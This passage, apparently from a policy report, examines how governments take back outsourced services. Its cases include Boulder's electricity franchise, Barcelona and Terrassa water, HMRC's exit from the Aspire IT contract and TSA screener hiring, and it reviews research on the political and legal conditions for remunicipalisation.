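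The council had refused to put a settlement with Xcel on the ballot in 2017. It accepted one in September 2020, and that November about 53% of voters approved a new franchise. The state regulator gave its approval in September 2021, according to the City of Boulder's *2021 accomplishments include regulatory approval, establishment of advisory panel* (2021).

Under the settlement, Boulder kept some of what it had paid for. The city can leave the new franchise at several points, and if it does, the regulator's decisions on separating the grid still apply. Xcel must send the city an updated model of the network every year. The settlement caps the purchase price at $200 million, adjusted for inflation from 2024. That is more than twice Boulder's last offer, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same property. The cap excludes legal costs, most substation equipment and any compensation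 for investments that Xcel could no longer recover if it lost Boulder's customers ("stranded assets").

Boulder had difficulty because the network it wanted to buy was both privately owned and shared. Berlin did not have to separate any pipes when it bought out its water company's investors, and Paris already owned its network when the leases expired. Boulder needed several court and regulatory decisions just to establish what it was buying, and Xcel could object each time.

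### Barcelona and the Catalan courts

In Barcelona, the city government's plan depended on a court annulling the existing arrangement. Aigües de Barcelona, a company with public and private owners, ran the water service for the city and surrounding municipalities. The private water company Agbar owned 70% of it, and the metropolitan authority and the holding company Criteria owned 15% each. The metropolitan authority had given Aigües de Barcelona a 35-year concession without a competitive tender.

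In 2016, the high court of Catalonia declared both the company's creation and the concession void. Public Services International, a union federation, credits the legal challenge to an activist alliance called Aigua és Vida ("Water is Life"). One judge dissented, arguing that Agbar's heavy past investment justified awarding the concession without competition. Agbar appealed.

Barcelona en Comú, the party governing the city, hoped Spain's Supreme Court would confirm the ruling so that it could begin returning the service to public control. In late 2019 the court instead upheld the mixed company, which Smart Water Magazine called a setback for the party. The concession still had most of its 35 years to run, so waiting for it to expire was impractical, and buying out Agbar would have meant paying for decades of expected profit. Berlin's government had avoided depending on a court by negotiating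 a purchase.

Smaller places in the region have had more success. A University of Barcelona study counts 40 Catalan municipalities that have taken back their water services since 2010. It estimates that doing so reduced Agbar's share of the Catalan market by more than five percentage points between 2017 and 2024, whereas competition for contracts had no significant effect on its dominance.

A dispute over money does not have to delay a handover. When the Catalan government was reclaiming Aigües Ter Llobregat, which supplies water to the Barcelona area, from the multinational Acciona, Acciona asked to keep running it until the courts had settled the financial side of the company's liquidation. The Catalan high court refused, reasoning that a later payment could compensate for any damage (Catalonia Today's *Catalan government to get ATLL keys*). Acciona then agreed to discuss handing over the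 facilities while the two sides still disagreed about money. In Boulder, by contrast, the city could not take possession while the legal questions were unresolved.

A court can also partly reverse a handover after it is complete. Terrassa, a city near Barcelona, began to municipalise its water in 2016, and its public company, Taigua, has run the service since 2018. On 18 April 2026, the Catalan high court ordered the city to return part of the service to the former private operator, Mina Pública d'Aigües de Terrassa. The order covers assets, customers and supply rights in the city centre and several other districts, as reported in apd.cat's *The TSJC orders Terrassa to return part of the municipalized water* (2026).

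The court gave the city three months to comply. Mina puts the number of customers affected at about 20,000, or 20% of Taigua's total (apd.cat, *TSJC obliges Terrassa to return in 3 months 20% of Taigua's clients*, 2026). When the ruling came out, the city was considering an appeal to the Supreme Court. In a dataset like Albalate and colleagues', Terrassa would count as a success that took about two years, although the city's right to part of the service was still in dispute eight years after the takeover.

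### Waiting for several contracts to end

A public body with several contracts can avoid many of these disputes by taking back each service as its contract expires. In France, a law of August 2015 provided for responsibility for water and sewerage to move from individual communes to groups of communes, so a group could inherit both public services and private contracts with different end dates. Lime, who was also vice-president of the Besançon group, told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that Besançon had given itself ten years from January 2018 to take back the services as their contracts ended. Ten years would be a very long delay by the study's standards, but the group chose that timetable and did not have to end any contract early.

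Britain is also replacing private passenger train operators with publicly owned companies as the operators' contracts end, under the Passenger Railway Services (Public Ownership) Act 2024. South Western Railway transferred first, in May 2025, followed by c2c in July and Greater Anglia in October. The government had an easier starting point than Boulder, because the public company Network Rail already owned most of the track. The private operators mostly leased their trains, and those leases can continue under a public operator. The government therefore did not have to buy a fleet or divide a network before taking over the services.

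## How do public bodies rebuild skills and systems they no longer have?

A public body can recover its pipes, trains or software and still lack people who know how to run them. It can often fill the posts within a year or two by taking on the provider's staff or recruiting new ones. Building experience takes much longer, and so does replacing old computer systems that only the provider understands. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, formally ended its largest computing contract in 2017. Eight years later it was still paying the same company to maintain some of its main tax systems.

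### How a public body loses its skills

When a public body delegates a service, the staff who ran it move to the provider, retire or find other work, and the public body has little reason to replace them. The provider then keeps the records of new work on its own systems. After some years, officials can no longer judge whether a price is fair or a repair is necessary, because none of them has done the work recently. Paris had nearly reached this point with its water service by 2001.

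The American political scientist Donald Kettl argued in *Sharing Power* (1993) that a government that contracts out has to be a "smart buyer" that knows what it wants, who could supply it and what it has received. Checking what it has received usually takes people who understand the work about as well as the supplier does, and those people leave once the work is contracted out.

Brinton Milward and Keith Provan used the term "hollow state" for a government that pays other organisations to deliver its services. In *Governing the Hollow State* (2000), they argued that officials in such a government mainly arrange networks of providers instead of managing their own staff. Officials can become good at this, but running a service takes different skills, so years of supervising contractors don't prepare an authority to take the work back.

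HMRC lost both technical and commercial skills under its Aspire contract. Its predecessor, the Inland Revenue, signed the contract with the computing company Capgemini in 2004, replacing an earlier outside supplier. Ten years later, Aspire accounted for 84% of HMRC's technology spending. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (2014), HMRC relied too heavily on its suppliers' technical skills between 2004 and 2012, which limited its ability to manage them commercially.

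Pressure to save money made this worse. In renegotiations between 2007 and 2009, HMRC got quick savings by giving up some of its protections. It lost the right to withdraw services from the contract, promised its suppliers a minimum amount of work and, until 2011, suspended its option to compare their prices with the market. When HMRC did compare prices, it found it was paying above market rates, so the suspension deprived it of some of the evidence it most needed.

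The auditors expected HMRC to spend £10.4 billion by 2017, compared with the £4.1 billion it had assumed when it chose Capgemini. HMRC had merged two departments' systems, ordered many more projects and extended the contract by three years, so the £6.3 billion difference is not a measure of overcharging. Aspire was reliable. Each employee lost an average of 387 working minutes to computer failures in 2013–14, down from 2,736 six years earlier. The good service may help explain why HMRC let its dependence grow for so long.

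### Replacing Aspire

HMRC began to rebuild in 2012, five years before the Aspire contract was due to end. It took back responsibility for the overall design of its systems and reached a non-binding agreement to directly manage Capgemini's two main subcontractors, Fujitsu and Accenture. It wanted to understand their work before putting it out to competition. The National Audit Office's *Replacing the Aspire contract* (2016) reports that HMRC took three years to put this agreement into effect, and finished only after promising a parliamentary committee that it would.

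Then, within about a year, HMRC wrote three business cases for the rest of the exit. In the table, net present value means the expected savings minus the costs, in today's money.

| Business case | Staff to bring in-house | Services to extend beyond June 2017 | Programme cost | Net present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Up to 3,100 | None | £563 million | £372 million |
| May 2015 | 3,100 | Three, for one to three years | £557 million | £492 million |
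| November 2015 | Undecided, but far fewer | Six, for three years | £654–694 million | £233–374 million |

Capgemini provisionally agreed in December 2014 to a complete exit by June 2017. Two months later, another government department announced that it would extend its own large computing contract. Capgemini argued that the government had changed its policy on extensions, and it refused to hand over some services early unless HMRC extended others. In July 2015, ministers approved only the first staff transfer and asked for other options for the rest. HMRC had also promised savings and extra tax revenue that depended on its computers running without interruption, which made a fast exit look riskier.

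The staff HMRC most needed were hard to attract. Capgemini's people knew HMRC's old systems, which made them hard to replace and sought after by other employers. Their basic pay was higher than civil servants', though total packages were broadly similar once pensions were included. HMRC therefore set up its own company, Revenue & Customs Digital Technology Services (RCDTS), which could match their pay without setting a precedent for the civil service.

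The company took on its first 228 staff and contractors in December 2015. Two more groups followed in October 2016 and March 2017, and a last one in July 2017, according to RCDTS's *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2018* (2018). The first three groups totalled about 750 people, roughly a quarter of the number originally planned.

Taking on these people did not give HMRC all the skills it needed. By April 2016, HMRC had assessed 1,061 of its computing staff, including those at the new company. On average, they still had to become competent in a quarter of the skills their jobs required. HMRC had filled 18 of 20 senior posts permanently, but the programme had had an interim commercial director since February 2015. Although HMRC wanted to depend less on outside expertise, it expected to get around 100 of the roughly 240 people the programme needed for the rest of 2016 from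 the private sector. It also expected to pay the consultants Bain & Co between £5 million and £20 million over three years.

HMRC considers the programme a success. It reports in the OECD's *The Columbus Programme* that Aspire ended on 30 June 2017 with no disruption, and that the programme cost less than planned and had already saved more than it cost. In December 2016, the head of the government's major-projects authority also said that the programme was costing less than expected. But about a quarter of the cost estimate was an allowance for over-optimism, which made it easier to stay within the estimate. HMRC's data centres also had outages in July 2017, and RCDTS reported more incidents than usual for the rest of that year. RCDTS attributed many of the problems to power supplies, so the change of provider may not have caused them.

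The exit was also less complete than the 2017 date suggests. In March 2022, HMRC gave Capgemini a new five-year contract to support some old but critical tax applications, and planned to use the contract less each year as it retired them. Instead, HMRC added £107 million to the contract in July 2025, bringing the total to £322 million. HMRC said in the official notice of the change, *Retained Core Business Services (CBP)* (2025), that switching supplier was "not feasible for technical reasons" because the applications were so complex. This was one of the grounds on which procurement law let HMRC avoid a new tender, so it had an incentive to put the point strongly. The claim is still believable because Capgemini had by then worked on HMRC's systems for 21 years.

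HMRC has also had trouble leaving Fujitsu's data centres, which were part of Aspire. It agreed to pay Fujitsu another £280 million, without competition, to keep three of them running until 2028, according to The Stack's *Hyperscaler, help! HMRC waves £500 million at the cloud for painful migration*. It then looked for a cloud provider to take over the work, and Computer Weekly reported that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was the only bidder. If HMRC meets its June 2028 deadline, it will leave these data centres eleven years after Aspire formally ended.

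### Probation: filling posts with inexperienced staff

In 2014 the British government split the probation service in England and Wales, which supervises offenders in the community. A public service kept the high-risk offenders, and companies under contract supervised the rest. In June 2021 the government brought the whole service back under public control. The legal change took effect on a fixed date, but the service was still short of staff nearly four years later.

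In March 2025 the Probation Service had the equivalent of 5,636 full-time probation officers, 79% of its target, according to the National Audit Office's *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025). It was about 1,500 officers short while supervising 241,540 people. Russell Webster's *Probation "weak" and short of 3,150 staff* (2025), a summary of the same audit, puts the total staff shortfall at 3,150. The service cost £1.45 billion to run in 2023–24.

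Auditors found that the service had also underestimated by around a third how many staff it would need to manage sentences, The Independent reported. Managers made this mistake even though they had current experience of the work, part of which had stayed in public hands since 2014.

New recruits could not make up for missing experience. The Probation Service met 26% of its performance targets in 2024–25, down from 50% in 2021–22. The National Audit Office's *Government must actively manage plan to boost weak Probation Service performance* attributed the decline to inexperienced staff and gaps in critical roles. Demand was also growing, so the figures do not isolate the effect of public control. HM Inspectorate of Probation (2025) similarly concluded that recruiting new officers was not enough to improve quality. It said the service needed stability for well-trained front-line officers, with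 strong leadership and the right resources. Recruitment cannot achieve this quickly, because new officers learn the job partly from experienced colleagues, and the service is short of them.

The service has reduced its work as well as adding staff. The National Audit Office's *Efficiency and resilience of the Probation Service* explains that in July 2024 the service, citing high workloads, cut back its supervision of low- and medium-risk offenders, broadly the same group that the companies had supervised. In May 2025 HMPPS, the agency that runs prisons and probation, published a five-year plan for managing risk (HMPPS, 2026), so the work should continue until 2030, nine years after reunification.

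### Hiring 56,000 airport screeners in a year

The United States government had to build a workforce for airport screening, a job it had never done. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines and airports hired private companies to screen passengers and baggage. A law passed in November 2001 created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which started with twelve employees. The law gave the agency a year to put federal employees in charge of screening passengers, and a few more weeks for baggage.

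It met the deadlines, but at a far higher cost than planned. The fullest explanation is in the *Review of the Transportation Security Administration's Management Controls Over the Screener Recruitment* (2005), by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which later took over the agency. The testing company NCS Pearson held the recruitment contract, and the table compares the contract's plan with the result. The costs per applicant are calculated from the other figures.

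| | Plan, February 2002 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners hired | 30,000 | 56,267 |
| Applicants assessed | 35,000 | 328,000 |
| Where the company assessed them | Its existing offices | About 150 temporary centres |
| Cost of the contract | $104 million | $741 million |
| Cost per applicant assessed | About $2,970 | About $2,260 |

TSA signed the contract before it knew how many screeners it needed. It had told bidders to assume between 28,000 and more than 50,000. Within a month of signing, it ordered the company to open temporary centres within two hours' drive of applicants' local airports, without working out what this would cost. It did not supply the schedule for the airports until mid-June. The company then had about thirteen weeks to find 129,000 qualified candidates, including a reserve for later vacancies. Far more applicants failed than expected. When it signed, TSA had one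 contracting officer, who was also responsible for several other large contracts.

The contract's cost per applicant fell, so the overrun was mainly due to the number of applicants. The cost per applicant should probably have fallen further, because a larger programme can spread its fixed costs over more applicants. Newspapers criticised the company's use of expensive hotels, including a resort in Telluride, Colorado, where it incurred about $1.7 million in costs and TSA hired 51 screeners. Federal auditors also found $298 million of expenses without adequate documentation. The inspector general could not calculate what the recruitment would have cost under the original plan.

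TSA met the deadline but still lacked a stable workforce. Some airports had too many screeners and others too few, so the agency set out to cut 6,000 posts during 2003 while still recruiting elsewhere. *Aviation Security* (Berrick, 2004) reports that staff from Congress's audit office later visited fifteen of the largest airports and found eleven below their authorised numbers. About 14% of screeners left each year, which for a workforce near the legal limit of 45,000 meant finding about 6,000 replacements. The agency covered gaps with overtime equal to some 2,300 full-time jobs, and at some airports the shortages made it hard for screeners to complete their training.

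Rapid hiring also strained the checks meant to keep out unsuitable people. TSA reviewed an estimated 1.7 million applications in 2002. Soon afterwards, the DHS Office of Inspector General opened a separate review because of reports that background checks were incomplete and possibly flawed.

### What research on backsourcing adds

Researchers in business computing call bringing outsourced work back in-house "backsourcing". They have studied why companies do it in more detail than how companies recover lost knowledge afterwards. *Information Systems Backsourcing*, by von Bary and Westner, describes research on backsourcing as a still-emerging field, in contrast to the large literature on outsourcing.

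A later review, *Backsourcing of IT with focus on software development*, divides the process into managing the change, managing the relationship with the supplier, building competence, building up the organisation and transferring ownership. It lists 14 kinds of positive outcome and nine kinds of negative outcome reported in earlier studies. These counts don't show how likely success is, because a rare outcome and a common one each count once.

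The thesis *Understanding knowledge re-integration in information systems backsourcing* argues that clients know less than their suppliers about the work they are taking back, which puts the project at risk. Its most useful finding for public bodies is that success depends as much on the supplier's ability to pass on knowledge as on the client's ability to absorb it. A client that has lost its experts may not know what to ask the supplier.

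HMRC had this difficulty because commercial restrictions prevented it from learning everything about its outsourced services in advance, so it had to plan partly on assumptions. It later reported that many of these were broadly right, but that some services were more complex than it had assumed. The thesis also suggests that staff and documents alone may not be enough, because both sides have to coordinate during the transfer. An outgoing supplier has little commercial reason to do this well unless the client pays for it or the contract requires it.

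### Ways of recovering skill

Transferring staff is the best-supported method, because the people who know the work keep doing it. In Britain, employees whose work moves to a new employer normally have a legal right to move with it on their existing terms. HMRC first tried this with 20 Capgemini staff in February 2015, on a service outside Aspire, and used the experience to prepare for transferring another 228 in December. The government's project reviewers judged the December transfer successful. The main limit is that these rights usually cover only people assigned to the service being transferred, which is one reason many of the specialists in Paris stayed with the companies.

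Public bodies can recruit people individually, including from the provider, to fill the senior posts that a transfer leaves empty. But recruits from industry may not know how government works. Many of TSA's managers in 2002 were executives on loan from private companies, with little or no experience of federal purchasing. In October 2017, HMRC appointed Jacky Wright as its chief digital officer on a two-year assignment from Microsoft, and Wright had to stay out of commercial decisions about that company. Such assignments bring in skills quickly, but the public body loses those skills when the assignments end unless its permanent staff have learned them.

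Transitional service contracts keep a service running more reliably than they rebuild skills. In Paris, they kept the water bills going out, but the city still had to buy a system and train its own staff. A contract does more to rebuild skills if it requires the provider to teach. Computer Weekly's *HMRC extends contract with Capgemini but embeds flexibility* reports that Capgemini's later extension included help in "growing HMRC's own IT capability". HMRC also used a build–operate–transfer arrangement with Fujitsu, in which they jointly set up a unit to manage cloud computing and HMRC took it over in June 2017. HMRC speaks well of the result, but neither case has an independent measure of what HMRC's staff learned.

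A phased return lets a public body make its early mistakes on a small part of the service. HMRC and the government's project reviewers both considered the phased plan of November 2015 less risky than the earlier ones. But each phase also requires another negotiation. In August 2015, Capgemini said that the prospect of several agreements had unsettled its staff and caused some to leave, and it pressed for a single agreement on everything that remained. The complaint served Capgemini's interests, but HMRC also had reason to worry, because it hoped to take on the people who were leaving.

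There is least evidence about help from other public bodies. HMRC's commercial team gained three people from the government's central purchasing agency, a small addition to a programme of more than 200. TSA wanted the temporary centres because it was copying the one-day assessments that the Federal Aviation Administration had used to recruit air marshals. The method had worked for air marshals, but TSA applied it to hundreds of thousands of applicants without comparing the cost of the centres with the cost of using the company's existing offices.

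### Mixed delivery and what it costs

In mixed delivery, a public body runs part of a service and contractors run the rest. This is a way to avoid losing skills in the first place, whereas the other methods start after the public body has decided to take the service back. The case for mixed delivery follows from Kettl's argument about smart buyers. Staff who do the work every day know what it costs, can check a contractor's claims, and can train others if the public body later takes back the rest. In Paris, the water producer SAGEP preserved the skills it used in this way, but those did not include billing.

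The United States kept some private airport screeners alongside its federal ones. Five airports retained contract screeners in a two-year pilot, and from November 2004 other airports could apply to use them too, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2004). The pilot was meant to test whether companies could match federal screeners under proper supervision (DHS Office of Inspector General, *Review of the TSA Passenger and Baggage Screening Pilot Program*, 2004). It gave the government a second workforce to compare with its own and kept some companies in the screening business.

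Few figures exist for the cost of mixed delivery, and HMRC's estimates are the most detailed. By November 2015, HMRC had recalculated the net present value of its May plan, which brought more work in-house, at £565 million. The plan it adopted was worth between £191 million and £332 million less, mostly because HMRC would keep paying suppliers' profit and overheads. It expected the gap in running costs to shrink to about 10% by 2020–21. HMRC accepted the extra cost in return for less risk to tax collection, a benefit it did not quantify.

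HMRC believed its own staff would be cheaper, so its premium was for keeping contractors. A public body that finds contractors cheaper pays the premium on its in-house staff instead. Suppose contractors would charge a council £10 million a year to collect all its refuse. The council runs a fifth of the rounds itself, at 15% above the contractors' price, which adds £300,000 a year. If knowing the real costs helps it negotiate 4% off the remaining £8 million, it saves £320,000, which more than covers the premium. If the knowledge makes no difference to the price, the council is paying 3% more for the ability to expand its own service later. That could still be worthwhile if contractors often fail or rarely compete for the work.

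Managing several providers also takes more effort than managing one. HMRC took over 250 contracts during the exit from Aspire and awarded ten new ones. In March 2016, HMRC listed among its main risks that its computing department and RCDTS would fail to work together, and that it was not equipped to deal with many suppliers at once. A public body that has lost its skills is likely to find managing several suppliers especially difficult at the start.

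A public body can also lose in-house capacity it has rebuilt. After a review of its suppliers, HMRC decided in 2021–22 to close the company it had created for the Aspire staff. Most of the services moved into HMRC itself, but the help desk went to Fujitsu and the network service to BT, according to RCDTS (2023). HMRC had run those two services itself for less than seven years. Of the company's 787 permanent staff, 565 became civil servants and 222 went to the two suppliers (Civil Service World's *HMRC adds 565 staff with 'skills in short supply' after in-house IT*). They moved under the same employment rules that had brought the Aspire staff in.

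## Under what political and legal conditions do governments take services back?

There are two main explanations for why governments take services back. The practical explanation is that officials act when a service costs too much or works badly. HMRC, for example, wanted to leave its Aspire contract because it was paying above market rates and depended too heavily on its suppliers. The political explanation is that politicians act because they, or their voters, believe the service belongs in public hands. This fits Paris, which took back its water after the mayor promised to do so before an election.

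Most statistical studies suggest that governments take services back for practical rather than political reasons, though politics has a measurable influence in Spain and the Netherlands. Whatever its reasons, a government needs a legal way to run the service itself and enough capacity to make that realistic.

### Practical reasons or political conviction?

The largest study covers the United States. In June 2017 ICMA, the local managers' association, sent a survey to the chief administrative officers of all counties and all municipalities with more than 2,500 people. ICMA's *Local Government & Alternative Service Delivery 2017* reports that 2,343 governments replied, or 17%. Mildred Warner and a colleague then used logistic regression to compare 2,187 governments. They found that governments took services back mainly for reasons of quality, cost savings and efficiency rather than political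 pressure.

Governments were more likely to report taking services back if they were larger, were in cities or suburbs, or had professional managers and more capacity. Debt, union membership and perceived financial stress had no effect. Governments that had studied privatisation were also more likely to take services back, which suggests that the same managers compare public and private provision and move services in either direction.

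These results partly reflect who answered the survey. A chief administrative officer may call a decision practical when a councillor would call it political. The response rate was 17%, and well-staffed governments may be over-represented because they have more time for long questionnaires.

Politics seems to have played a somewhat larger role in Dutch waste collection. Gradus and Budding's *Political and Institutional Explanations for Increasing Re-municipalization* uses logistic regression to study changes between 1999 and 2014. About half the municipalities changed how they collected waste, and the paper finds some evidence that ideology influenced the choice. Although 60% of the changes were towards outside production, which includes companies that municipalities own, more municipalities left private firms than turned to them.

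*Political and financial factors motivating privatisation, its reverse and corporatisation* (Gradus, Dijkgraaf and Budding, 2024), a follow-up covering 1998 to 2018, found an outward share of 56%. Conservative-liberal councillors tended to favour private firms and municipally owned companies. Municipalities with higher unemployment were slower to move waste collection outside, perhaps because councillors wanted to protect local jobs.

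Researchers used a panel logit model to study 141 Spanish municipalities of 20,000 to 50,000 people from 2014 to 2016. A wish for greater efficiency, an approaching election, and political corruption detected the year before all influenced the decision to take services back. Albalate, Bel and colleagues found a stronger political effect in Spanish water services, perhaps because water is more political than most services. Councils governed by far-left parties were much more likely to choose public operation of water.

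The most direct evidence of politicians' own reasons comes from French urban transport. *Why and how often do authorities remunicipalise urban public transport?* (Desmaris and Van de Velde, 2024) counts 29 returns to public operation between 1995 and mid-2022. The networks involved made up about 9% of those outside the Paris region but served 19% of the population. The researchers interviewed people involved in 13 of the cities and scored the importance of each motive from 0 to 3. Political motives received 40% of the points, economic ones 26%, and difficulties with tenders and contracts 25%.

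The political category is broad, however, and many managers would call its two largest items practical: responding better to the region's transport needs and shortening the chain of decisions. A preference for public management as such received 17 of the 197 points, or about 9%, although it came up in seven of the 13 cities.

Desmaris and Van de Velde also recorded what prompted each decision. The end of a contract played a part in 11 of the 13 cities, a major change to the network in eight, a coming election in four, and a change of political majority in three. In Montpellier, for instance, the new council wanted to make public transport free, which upset the finances of the existing contract. Nice took its network back in 2013 because irregularities in a tender had exposed it to lawsuits. About 70% of the 29 returns were fairly small steps, from a partly privately owned company to an entirely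 public one.

Researchers therefore reach different explanations partly because they ask different people and label the answers differently. Both explanations can also be true of the same decision, as they probably were in Paris.

### Why the threat to leave has to be believable

A dissatisfied government can act only if it has an alternative to its current provider. In *Water under the Bridge*, Chong, Saussier and Silverman (2015) used data from 1998 to 2008 to test how much this matters in France, where some municipalities run their own water services and others hire companies.

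In the study, after allowing for differences in local conditions, water from private companies cost significantly more than publicly supplied water in municipalities with fewer than 10,000 residents, but not in larger ones. When contracts came up for renewal, larger municipalities were significantly less likely to keep a company that charged an "excessive" price, while in small municipalities an excessive price made no difference. Ideology had little or no influence on these decisions.

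Chong and colleagues conclude that small municipalities overpay because they have weaker alternatives. When a company knows its customer cannot easily leave, it can charge more than it needs to stay in business there. Economists call this extra income a quasi-rent, and the customer's cost of leaving limits how large it can be.

Suppose a town could run its own water service for C a year, but leaving its contractor would cost a one-off S. If the alternative is a new n-year contract, the town saves money by leaving only if the contractor would charge more than C + S/n a year, ignoring interest.

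A hypothetical large town could run its service for €10 million a year and would spend €2.4 million on leaving its private contract. Spread over 12 years, roughly the average French contract length, that is €200,000 a year, so the company can overcharge by 2% before the town would save money by leaving. A hypothetical small town could run its service for €500,000 a year, but it also needs billing software, legal advice and an engineer. If leaving costs it €900,000, or €75,000 a year, the company can overcharge by 15%.

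Being able to take a service back gives a town bargaining power only if the company also believes the town might do it. The companies in Paris negotiated seriously over the handover only once they accepted that the city intended to go through with it.

A government can also replace a contractor with a rival company, but only if rivals bid. In French urban transport they often did not, and half the tenders in 2000–2001 drew a single bidder, according to Desmaris and Van de Velde. In 2005 the French competition authority penalised the three main operators for agreements to avoid competing with one another in the 1990s. Between 1995 and 2021, only 26% of tenders led to a change of operator. In such a market, a city's only serious alternative to its current operator may be to run the service itself.

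Keeping some of the work appears to make public operation a more realistic alternative. Mayol and Saussier (2021), in *Contract Renewals, Prices and Deprivatizations*, examined more than 3,700 privately operated French water services between 2008 and 2018. Part of the water price there pays the company, and the rest pays the municipality for investment and for supervising the contract. Municipalities that kept a larger share of the price were more likely to switch to public operation at renewal, as were those in areas where more of the other services were publicly run.

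Mayol and Saussier infer that municipalities with more responsibilities had kept more knowledge, which made leaving cheaper. Causation could also run the other way, because a municipality that already plans to leave may take on more of the work first. The study uses each municipality's share of responsibilities from before the switch, but that doesn't rule out this possibility.

In *Get What You Pay For?*, Chabrost, Porcher and Saussier studied more than 1,200 French municipalities at contract renewal between 1998 and 2015, including nearly 130 that returned to public operation. Expected prices and leakage influenced the choice, but municipalities also imitated one another. Neighbours may have had this influence for more than one reason. A nearby public operator can offer advice or staff, and it gives a council with little expertise of its own an example to copy.

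Campaigners argue that threatening to leave a contractor can save a city a lot of money, even if it stays. *Reclaiming Public Services* reports that French cities that kept their contractors often obtained steep price cuts. But Mayol and Saussier found that renewing a contract reduced the company's part of the price by only about 3% on average. The municipality's part rose by a similar proportion, so customers paid almost the same as before. The steep cuts were probably exceptions, won by cities that the companies feared losing.

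The French result may not hold elsewhere, because larger towns are not always more demanding customers. Albalate, Bel and colleagues (2022), in *Contract Renewal in Urban Water Services, Incumbent Advantage, and Market Concentration*, analysed 215 Spanish water tenders from 2008 to 2019. Competition and transparency made a new company more likely to win, but larger towns seemed, if anything, to favour the existing one.

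### What the law allows

European Union law lets governments run services themselves, but it normally requires a tender if they hire another organisation. A public operator with its own legal identity could count as another organisation, so without an exception, Paris might have had to let Veolia and Suez bid against Eau de Paris.

The EU's 2014 directive on public procurement lets a public body give work to an operator without a tender if the body controls the operator much as it controls its own departments, the operator does more than 80% of its work for that body, and private investors hold no direct stake, with narrow exceptions. Regulation 1370/2007 contains a similar rule for public transport and confines the operator to the authority's own territory. A city's bus company that gets work this way therefore cannot also compete for contracts across the country.

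National law determines which kinds of operator a government can create. In May 2010 France introduced the *société publique locale*, a company under private law whose shareholders are all local authorities. They can give it work without a tender. Of the 23 transport authorities that Desmaris and Van de Velde recorded returning to public management after that, 18 chose this form. Returns rose from about 0.4 a year before 2012 to 2.1 a year afterwards. The new law was probably one cause, since people in six of the 13 cities said it had helped prompt the decision. Several large cities also changed their transport policies in those years.

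Employment law can help a government take a service back, but it can also make doing so more expensive. A 2001 EU directive gives employees the right to move with their work, the same kind of right that brought the Aspire staff to HMRC. The public body must then take on and pay all the staff the contractor employed on the service.

In Spain, other national rules conflicted with this duty. After the financial crisis, annual budget laws allowed public bodies to replace only a fraction of the staff who left. Law 27/2013, a reform of local government, then required a municipality to show that a public company would be more sustainable and efficient than running the service through its own administration. It also barred municipalities under a financial adjustment plan from creating new public bodies.

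A Spanish town could therefore be required to take on a contractor's employees even though its own hiring was limited and it had no right to set up a company to employ them. The constitution also requires public bodies to recruit on merit. The contractor's employees had usually not gone through a public competition, so lawyers could dispute the employees' status after the transfer.

Despite these rules, 40 Catalan municipalities have taken back their water since 2010, but the rules gave opponents more grounds for a legal challenge. Such rules may also explain part of the difference in completion rates between countries with different legal traditions, though the available figures cannot show how much.

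### Paris and Naples after the decision

A government that has the votes and the legal right to take over a service still has to support the new operator afterwards. *Remunicipalisation of water services in Europe* (Turri, 2022) compares Paris with Naples, which chose a similar public model in 2011. Both cities wanted a public-law operator with civil society representatives on its board. Turri interviewed 27 people, 18 of them about Naples, where less research existed.

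Naples should have had the easier task. The city already owned ARIN, the company that supplied its drinking water, so it had no private operator to remove. It only had to turn ARIN into a public-law body, which it named ABC Napoli. (On a strict definition, this was a change of legal form and not a remunicipalisation.)

| | Paris | Naples |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier operators | Two private companies and a part-private producer | A company owned by the city |
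| Popular campaign | Almost none | Strong, both locally and nationally |
| Local preparation | Several years of studies | Very little |
| Operator's independence | Its own finances and legal autonomy | City approval for every management decision |
| Leadership | The same politician throughout | Three successive groups |
| City finances | Effective tax collection | Debt of almost €5 billion, and at most half of taxes collected |

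In Naples, lawyers from the national water movement ran the new body until 2014. They had planned to give board seats to ordinary residents, but few were willing to do unpaid work they felt unqualified for. The city had also changed the company's legal form without the required approval from a regional water authority, because that authority did not yet exist. Italy's highest administrative court eventually accepted the change, and ABC Napoli took over the drinking water service in 2014, three years after the city's decision.

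Maurizio Montalto, an environmental lawyer from the local campaign, then took charge and opened water policy planning to all residents. But the city also wanted ABC Napoli to run the sewers and hire 99 workers from a pumping plant. An internal study found that the company could not afford so many new employees and that the sewers were too dangerous to work in. Montalto's side proposed hiring the workers under a three-year financial plan and asked the city to pay for making the sewers safe. The city refused and removed Montalto.

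The next head was a former member of the city government. Between 2017 and 2019, ABC Napoli hired about 230 people, including the 99, from other city-owned companies that were close to failing. Its staff costs rose by almost €3 million. Operating profit fell from €3.9 million in 2010 to about €61,000 in 2018.

An activist and an employee told Turri that candidates had promised to save these jobs in exchange for votes. The company's financial accounts can't confirm this, but they show that the hiring was expensive for a company of this size, although part of the fall in profit may have come earlier. A public operator need not make a profit, and the city kept 230 people in work. But ARIN had used some of its profits to renew the network and build a treatment plant. ABC Napoli stopped work on the plant and sold almost all its solar installations. It also published its accounts irregularly and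 made them harder to understand. Water quality stayed excellent, however, and leakage fell from 41% to 27.4%.

Paris had more continuity because the same politician oversaw the renegotiation, the preparations and the takeover. Anne Le Strat, a Green councillor who had campaigned against water privatisation, became head of the water producer SAGEP after the 2001 election and deputy mayor in 2008. Turri considers this continuity the main reason the results stayed close to the original aims. Eau de Paris was also legally independent and had a recently renovated network, and the city could collect its taxes.

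We can't tell which of these differences mattered most, because the comparison covers only two cities and they differ in so many ways. It does suggest that early enthusiasm is a poor guide to what follows. Naples had a mass movement, and more than 95% of those who voted in Italy's 2011 referendum opposed water privatisation. But ABC Napoli lacked a city government that would leave it enough money for the network and let its managers refuse a request.

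Neither city gave residents the role it had promised them. Paris chose which associations would represent users. In 2017, according to Turri, one association's representative proposed studying whether Eau de Paris should expand across the metropolitan area. The dispute that followed ended with the closure of the citizens' supervisory body.

### Who resists, and how well it works

Providers have the most to lose, and they have resisted most successfully where they had a legal claim to the assets or the contract, as Agbar did in Barcelona and Xcel did in Boulder. In Paris, the companies' leases were ending anyway, and neither they nor the councillors who went to court could stop the return to public control.

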